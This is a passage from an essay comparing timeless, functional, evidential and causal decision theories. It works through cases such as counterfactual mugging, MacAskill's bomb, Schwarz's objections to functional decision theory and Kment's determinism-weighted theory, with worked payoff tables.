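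DiGiovanni is right that losing bets are a poor reason to change one's mind about a coin. But Beauty could believe that heads has a probability of 1/3 and still follow the plan that looked best on Sunday. DiGiovanni rejects this option because he sees no reason to give weight to a world she now knows isn't real. Conitzer's coloured rooms example makes the option more attractive, because Beauty's beliefs aren't in question there and the fault can only lie in how she chooses.

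### Whether timeless decision theory escapes

A timeless agent handles Parfit's hitchhiker and the termite letter by recalculating observations that depend on her decision. This doesn't help her with Beauty's waking, the colour of the room or the calculator's display, because they don't depend on what she decides. She therefore updates on them as an evidential agent does.

The formula for timeless value also has no term for who or when the agent is. A causal diagram can include a coin and two wakings, but it has no node for "today is Tuesday". In the original problem, both wakings run the same computation on the same information, so a timeless Beauty sets both choices at once and counts a loss of $20 after tails. She still needs a probability for tails. If waking tells her only that Beauty wakes at least once, that probability stays at 1/2 and she values the bet at zero. If she instead assigns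 tails 2/3, she double counts, as an evidential agent does. TDT doesn't specify which probability she should use, and it leaves the same gap in Christiano's case.

Conitzer's coloured rooms raise a different difficulty. The diagram can represent the fact that there is a white waking, which settles the probabilities, but it isn't clear whether Beauty runs one computation in the two rooms or two. Yudkowsky defined a computation as a procedure with fixed inputs. If the colour counts as an input, she runs two computations, and setting the output of one needn't affect the other. But he also thought that Andy in a green room and a simulated Andy in a blue one would very probably choose alike, and TDT relies on such links when a predictor's copy isn't exact. If a single output determines her choice in both rooms, a timeless Beauty accepts the waking bet and is Dutch-booked.

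| Bet | What TDT leaves open | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| $20 on heads against $10 on tails | Whether heads has probability 1/2 or 1/3 | $0 or −$6.67 |
| $1 against $1,000 on the calculator | Whether "true" has probability 50% or 99% | −$4.51 or $0.88 per copy |
| The waking bet in a white room | Whether the rooms run two computations or one | −2 or 4 |

Functional decision theory and Dai's updateless theory do better, because their agents don't rule out the "black, grey" sequence when they see a white room. They value accepting the bet at −1.5 if their choice affects only white rooms and at −3 if it affects both, so they refuse either way. An evidential agent who keeps her Sunday probabilities gets the same two figures by conditioning.

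## Whether doing better shows that a theory is right, 2017 to 2026

A Dutch book counts against a way of deciding because anyone who decides that way loses money. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply a broader test of the same kind. They judge a theory by "utility achieved", the average utility its followers would get if they faced a problem repeatedly. They argue that functional decision theory (FDT) does better on this test than both EDT and CDT.

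### Utility achieved

In one of their cases, a blackmailer has written a program that will publish a damaging secret unless her victim wires her $1,000. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000 and also hurt the blackmailer, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Once it is running, causal and evidential agents both pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program. A functional agent would refuse to pay, so the blackmailer doesn't start it.

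The table compares this case with three earlier ones. The predictor is right 99% of the time about the boxes and always right in the other two cases. Termites are present in 1% of houses.

| Average result | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Transparent boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| Termite letter | −$10,000 | −$10,990 | −$10,000 |
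| Blackmail program | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |

Newcomb's problem counts against CDT alone, the termite letter counts against EDT alone, and the other two cases count against both. An agent following timeless decision theory would do as well as one following functional decision theory, but so would an updateless evidential agent. The table therefore favours TDT over ordinary EDT, but it doesn't show that an agent needs to intervene on her computation.

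The functional agent's success has a price. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly starts the program against 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000, so a functional agent refuses even with the blackmailer's letter in her hand. She knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will now cost her $1,000,000. She pays only if the error rate is above 0.1%. (The paper has her paying at 0.011%, evidently a slip for 0.11%.)

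One version of Death in Damascus counts only against CDT. Death predicts perfectly, but for $1 you can flip a truly random coin to choose your city, which gives you an even chance of escaping. A causal agent treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so he thinks he has at least an even chance without the coin and doesn't pay for it. Functional and evidential agents expect to die without the coin, so they pay.

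Causal theorists usually answer such arguments by appealing to dominance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every theory has its own version of dominance, depending on what it holds fixed. Taking both boxes is better if you hold the contents of the box fixed, but taking one is better if you hold fixed the match between prediction and choice. They conclude that only utility can decide between the theories, and add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. They think it would be strange if you had to hide the correct theory from her.

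Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, which are much like Yudkowsky's decision-determined ones. In a fair problem, the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They admit that fairness is hard to define. For example, if somebody has a copy of a functional agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does, the functional agent always loses, even though the punishment depends only on what people do.

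### Paying for a coin that has already landed

TDT fails this test in a case that Vladimir Nesov published in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). It is Dai's coin-toss case with the sides swapped. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 if it predicted that you would pay when asked. You know that Omega never lies and that you will never meet it again.

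| | Someone who would pay | Someone who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Average before the toss | $4,950 | $0 |
| After heads | $10,000 | $0 |
| After tails | −$100 | $0 |

Nesov asks whether handing over the money is "an example of winning". If we judge by utility achieved, it counts as winning when we average over everyone who might meet Omega, but not when we look only at people whose coin landed tails. According to LessWrong, the forum where Nesov and Yudkowsky published their essays, Nesov noted that the slogan "rationalists should win" could be a reason to refuse.

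LessWrong's pages give different accounts of what TDT recommends in counterfactual mugging. An older wiki page, *Counterfactual mugging*, says TDT's answer is undefined. The page on TDT, which Abram Demski edited in February 2025, says TDT gets the case wrong because it updates on its observations before calculating expected utility. The formula for timeless value supports Demski, since it keeps the coin's result fixed and so implies that the agent should refuse to pay. Yudkowsky wanted to pay, but in 2009 he had no formal rule that implied he should.

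Demski's explanation needs a qualification because, according to the same page, TDT wins in Parfit's hitchhiker. TDT updates on the coin's result but not on the traveller's arrival in the city, which depends on her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares call the hitchhiker and the transparent boxes exactly equivalent, so a timeless agent who sees the million also leaves the $1,000 behind.

Before the toss, a timeless agent would give up to $4,950 to bind herself to pay Omega. After tails, she would want to be released from that commitment. Yudkowsky had objected to the same conflict in causal agents, so TDT fails the test of reflective consistency that he had set for its rivals. An evidential agent who is sure that the coin landed tails also refuses to pay, as does a causal agent. The case therefore favours updateless theories over all three and gives TDT no advantage over EDT.

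Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if Omega made such offers regularly. But a causal agent may also pay in that case, since paying now improves her chances in the next round.

A symmetrical version makes a stronger case for paying. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other result. Payers always end up with $9,900 and refusers with nothing, so refusers no longer do better after tails. An evidential agent pays if paying after tails is good evidence that she would have paid after heads. This version therefore counts mainly against CDT.

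Dai's updateless theory was the first response to the original case. FDT also pays, because its formula doesn't condition on what the agent has observed. Demski describes the 2017 paper as neutral about updating, a description that fits the paper's informal aims better than its formula. He also reports that its authors hoped to cover both TDT and Dai's theory and invited Dai to join them. Dai declined because the paper treated logical dependence as a kind of causation, while he had meant his theory to be much closer to EDT. FDT thus kept TDT's use of intervention but dropped its updating on whatever the agent doesn't control.

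### Good dispositions and good acts

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), where he denies that utility achieved is a neutral test. If a blackmailer has already written to you, you lose less by following CDT. If you can already see what is in the transparent box, you get more by following CDT, whether the box holds a million dollars or nothing. Agents who follow FDT do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets into each situation. An engineer choosing what kind of agent to build should count that, but Schwarz doesn't think it determines what somebody already in the situation should do.

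The engineer could also change what the agent wants. A causal agent who is too proud to pay blackmailers, or who cares as much about her twin's prison sentence as about her own, gets the results claimed for FDT. This is a fair point about which agents evolution might favour, but it doesn't help a selfish agent, who would have to start caring about something else.

One of Schwarz's readers replied that the situations in which causal agents do better are impossible if the predictor is perfect and rare if she is good but imperfect. Schwarz agreed that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population. He preferred to ask how well a theory does across many decision problems, regardless of how those problems came about, but admitted that he couldn't prove that this test was better.

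If he is right, the hitchhiker, the transparent boxes and the blackmail program no longer favour TDT over EDT, because an evidential agent does best once she is in those situations. The greater wealth of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem also no longer favours either theory over CDT. An evidentialist can still defend one-boxing, because she argues that it has the better expected result given what she knows, whatever happens to other people.

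Schwarz also has a case in which functional agents seem to do worse on any sensible measure. You are deciding whether to have a child, which would make you miserable. There is an 80% chance that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT; otherwise, he would have had you anyway. Life without a child is worth 100 to you, life with one is worth 40, and never existing is worth 0. A functional agent compares 40 for having a child with 0.2 × 100 = 20 for not having one, so she has the child. Causal and evidential agents know that they exist, so they stay childless and get 100.

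A timeless agent also has the child if her father ran the same computation as she does. FDT does better on average only if the average includes people who are never born. A commenter objected that the line of reluctant parents must have begun with someone who had no such reason to have a child. Schwarz replied that the case requires only a good chance that her father followed FDT. The case favours both EDT and CDT over TDT.

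His other objections concern what a functional agent is supposed to imagine. TDT already faced one of them, which is that a mathematical impossibility implies everything in standard logic. If a function that in fact outputs "one box" had output "two boxes", the opaque box would be both empty and full. The agent's probabilities also become incoherent if she supposes a falsehood of arithmetic while remaining certain of the axioms that refute it. And if she imagines a different output for one problem, nobody has said whether the function's outputs for other problems should stay the same.

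Schwarz asks why an agent who follows FDT doesn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act in this problem". That is an ordinary centred proposition, true of some possible agents and false of others, so she wouldn't have to suppose anything impossible. An evidential agent can condition on it, and if she uses her initial probabilities, she is following updateless EDT. This part of Schwarz's criticism gives an evidentialist a reason to adopt what she likes from FDT without the intervention.

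He also thinks the definition of a fair problem begs the question. It requires the outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour, but the theories differ on what dependence is. If dependence is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it is causal, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

### The bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) gives the best-known case against FDT. In it, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, which will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right box. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, she tells you that she predicted you would take the right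 box. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't influence anybody else.

Under FDT, you should take the left box. If your decision function output "left", the predictor would have foreseen it and there would be no bomb, so you would save $100. TDT gives the same answer, because whether there is a bomb depends on the output of your computation. Under EDT and CDT, you should pay the $100.

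MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation in this case violates a principle that any theory should respect. If you are certain what situation you are in and what each act will give you, you should take the act that gives you the most. Defenders of FDT reply that a person who would take the left box almost never finds a bomb in it. If burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars, that person loses D divided by a trillion trillion on average, while a person who would take the right box loses about $100. It is therefore better to be the person who would take the left box unless D is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

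*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* answers MacAskill's objections one by one, beginning with his bomb case. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) also defends the theory, starting from the claim that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. This explains why an agent that follows functional decision theory would rarely face the bomb, but MacAskill's objection is about what such an agent does when it faces one.

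His principle also forbids paying Parfit's driver and leaving $1,000 in a transparent box, so anyone who accepts those choices has already rejected it. The bomb case raises the stakes but adds no new kind of consideration. Still, it is reasonable to be more confident that you shouldn't burn to death for $100 than that you should pay the driver, and to that extent the case favours both EDT and CDT over TDT.

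EDT's advantage depends on how the predictor works. In *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, the prediction is about what you would do on seeing the bomb. Suppose the predictor makes this prediction by showing a simulated bomb to a simulation that can't tell itself from you. An evidential agent who cares about the real person's fate, and who uses the minimal reference class, then also takes the left box. If she takes it, the simulation did too, so the real box is almost certainly empty. Since she sees a bomb, she is almost certainly the simulation. She avoids the left box only if she is sure that she is real.

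### Which processes run your computation

MacAskill argues that FDT also takes two boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. For example, a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor isn't running the agent's decision function or anything like it, so an FDT agent would treat the link between its choice and the prediction as a statistical correlation and take both boxes. Yet the case for one-boxing didn't seem to depend on how the predictor worked. Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT could accept two-boxing here, but MacAskill thinks that would remove much of its appeal.

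This objection is weaker than it looks. Suppose the predictor fills box B for every Scot and nobody else. A player who knows she is Scottish knows that the box is full, so under EDT she takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. Her nationality screens off her choice from the prediction: once she knows it, her choice gives her no further evidence about what was predicted, just as chewing gives no further evidence of a gene to someone who knows she has the craving. EDT and TDT differ only if she doesn't know what the predictor relied on. Even then, under TDT she takes one box if she thinks there is more than about a 1-in-1,000 chance that the prediction depends on her computation.

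MacAskill also imagines a physical condition that leads both to one-boxing and to money in the box. FDT treats the condition like a gene and takes both boxes. But if somebody looks for the condition and fills the box accordingly, and that person counts as a predictor, FDT takes one box. There are many intermediate cases between a simple mechanism and a sophisticated predictor, and at some point a tiny physical change will reverse FDT's recommendation.

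Any theory that maximises expected utility has thresholds at which a small change in the case changes its recommendation. EDT has one where the predictor is 50.05% accurate, but one-boxing and two-boxing are worth almost the same there. If a process either runs your computation or doesn't, a tiny change could make a difference of nearly a million dollars. A timeless agent can smooth out this jump by assigning a probability to the process running her computation, but only if there is a fact about whether it does.

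MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which function a physical process computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign only where the ordinary one shows none. The two machines compute the same function in different notation if the sign means "positive" to the foreign calculator's users, and different functions if it means "negative". Nothing in the machines determines which description is right. Many theories of computation also imply that one physical process runs many computations at once. Parts of an economy might happen to match your decision function, and you would then have to imagine them changing with your choice.

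A defender of TDT could answer that the computations needn't be the same, since anyone who knows how the signs are related can work out either display from the other. But this brings back Drescher's objection, because being able to infer one thing from another doesn't show that the first depends on the second. EDT needs only the inference, so this argument favours EDT over TDT. The advantage is smaller for an evidential agent who thinks she may be a simulation, since she also has to decide which processes could be her.

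### Paying for more bad news

Yudkowsky and Soares accuse evidential agents of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but their reason is not that evidential agents take one box in Newcomb's problem. Like causal decision theory, functional decision theory ignores what an act reveals about facts the agent can't influence, but it counts the prediction among the things she can influence. It therefore recommends one-boxing without treating the act as news. Meacham's cohesive decision theory does the same, because it tells you to act as you would have wanted to bind yourself to act at the beginning of your life.

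They therefore offer a case of their own. Captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First they put him in a cell for two rounds, and he sees a coloured light in each round. After tails the light is red with probability 90% and green with probability 10%, and after heads the chances are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is also red. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

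Paying can't affect the coin and doesn't influence any later decision, so John shouldn't pay. The numbers below are based on 100 imagined runs after heads and 100 after tails.

| | Red lights after heads | Red lights after tails | Share of red lights that come with torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| John never pays | 20 | 180 | 90.0% |
| John always pays | 29 | 189 | 86.7% |

If John pays, he bought some of the red lights he sees, so a red light is weaker evidence of tails. If he follows evidential decision theory and reasons as a thirder, paying lowers the probability he assigns to torture from 0.9 to about 0.867. His expected payment, given that he sees red, is about $1.92, so he pays as long as avoiding torture is worth more than about $58 to him. Over all runs, paying loses him $1.09 on average and doesn't change how often the captors torture him, which is half the time.

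Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns you the day before each migraine. For an extra fee, it will also send you false warnings, so that each warning is less alarming. Nobody should pay for the false warnings. John has an evidential reason to pay now because paying suggests that he paid before, and therefore that the light in front of him may be a false warning.

A halfer doesn't pay, because for him a red light shows only that at least one light is red, and the probability of tails given that is 0.99/1.18, or about 0.839, whether he pays or not. To block this reasoning, Isaacs and Levinstein use another coin to decide which round's light is bright and which is dim, a device like Titelbaum's coloured papers. John then never has the same experience twice, so halfers and thirders agree that, given a dim red light, the probability of torture is 90% if he doesn't pay and 86.7%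 if he does.

The tickle defence doesn't help John, because the correlation comes from what he does and not from a desire he could notice beforehand. Memory loss isn't essential, since twins who are sure to choose alike could replace the two rounds. But the version with brightness needs the stipulation that John makes the same choice under bright and dim lights. Without that link, paying under a dim light wouldn't change his probability of torture. The case relies on the same kind of link as Conitzer's Dutch book.

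John's case also makes the argument from riches count against EDT. Earlier attempts were less convincing. Frank Arntzenius described agents who lose money in the long run because somebody has predicted whether their bets will win. Ian Wells described an evidential agent who was sure to end up poorer than a causal one, but the two agents had different beliefs about what they would do, so they didn't face quite the same problem. John's case has no unusual predictor, and payers do no better than non-payers in any run.

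Under CDT and FDT, John keeps his dollar. He also keeps it under TDT, because he recalculates how many red lights there would be and finds that the coin doesn't depend on his decision. The case therefore favours TDT over ordinary EDT but not over CDT. An updateless evidential agent also refuses, since paying looks like a worthless plan before any light comes on. The ordinary evidential agent goes wrong because she conditions on an observation that her own policy makes more common.

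### Letting determinism decide

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* (2023), Boris Kment looks for a theory that handles Newcomb's problem and also some of the cases in which CDT does badly. The paper begins with a bet devised by Ahmed. You can raise your arm or keep it down. P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together guarantee that you keep it down. You are certain of determinism, so you know that P is true if and only if you keep your arm down.

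| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

CDT treats P as settled, and raising her arm pays an agent $9 more whether P is true or false. A causal agent therefore raises it, but P is then false and she loses $1. An evidential agent keeps her arm down and wins $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that keeping it down is right. A timeless theorist would probably agree, since whether yesterday's facts guarantee an act depends on what the agent's computation does with them.

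In Kment's view, you should hold fixed every fact that your decision doesn't causally affect, and you should evaluate an act on the assumption that those facts allow it. His theory then becomes a mixture of the other two:

Value of a = d × V(a) + (1 − d) × U(a)

Here d is your probability that the unaffected facts settle whether you do a, given that they allow you to do a. V(a) is the act's evidential value if they settle it, and U(a) is its causal value if they don't.

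In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, someone who is sure that the past settles her choice follows EDT. She values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. Someone who is sure that the past doesn't settle her choice follows CDT. If she also thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there, she values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000.

Most people are sure of neither. Suppose you give determinism a 5% probability and think you are equally likely to choose either way. Half of the deterministic possibilities rule out any given act, so d is 0.025/0.975, or about 2.6%. Taking one box is then worth about $512,600, and taking both is worth about $488,400. Taking one box is worth more as long as you give determinism more than about a 0.2% chance.

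On the earlier figures, the same person also chews the gum, because her chance of survival is 0.507 if she does and 0.459 if she doesn't. Kment's theory can thus recommend the pair of choices that Yudkowsky found people want. But if her probability of determinism rose above about 17.5%, she would give up the gum, unless she knew her own desires well enough to use the tickle defence. It is hard to believe that her view of physics should matter so much to whether she chews gum. TDT and EDT don't make the choice depend on it in this way.

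Kment discusses a related objection. If you are certain that the past gives one of your acts a 99.99% chance without guaranteeing it, you follow CDT. If you are certain that the past guarantees one of them, you follow EDT, and the value of two-boxing falls from $501,000 to $11,000. He replies that what matters is the probability of the million given that the facts allow the act, and that this probability changes just as suddenly. This explains the jump, but the predictor's accuracy is the same in both cases and seems a better guide to what you should do.

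His account supports EDT over CDT when the past determines what you do, but gives no reason to prefer TDT to EDT. An agent who follows it also refuses to pay Parfit's driver or Omega, because she treats what has already happened as fixed.

### Updateless theories in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, the page that Demski edited described TDT as a theory that FDT had replaced. Updateless theories now have the best record on utility achieved, but it is hard to specify which probabilities an agent should start from. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega, being someone who pays is worth $4,950(1 − p) on average and being someone who refuses is worth $10,000p, so paying is the better policy when p is below about 33%.

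When Omega appears, you learn that you haven't met No-mega. An agent who started with p at 50% and never updates must still refuse to pay. Other commenters replied that before meeting either, you have little reason to think No-mega so likely. That may be true, but it makes the right choice depend on what you would have thought before you had any evidence about either.

Another difficulty is that updateless agents have to care about people they might have been. An agent who cares only about the person she now knows herself to be gains nothing when Omega rewards somebody in a world where the coin landed heads. FDT still needs the diagram of logical dependence that its authors left open in 2017. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a LessWrong essay from June 2025, also disputes that FDT always approves of itself.

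The title of *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests a more modest reading that almost everybody can accept, on which these theories tell us which commitments to make. If you could bind yourself before the predictor studied you, EDT and CDT would both tell you to commit to paying the driver, and even to taking the left box. The remaining dispute is whether someone who never made the commitment should act as if she had. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should, because a predictor responds to what she will do and not to whether she made a promise. DiGiovanni thinks she shouldn't, and in 2026 he objected to defending a decision theory by starting from the verdicts one wants. An evidential agent who shares his view would commit to paying Omega if she heard about the offer before the toss, but would keep her $100 if she first heard about it after the coin landed tails.
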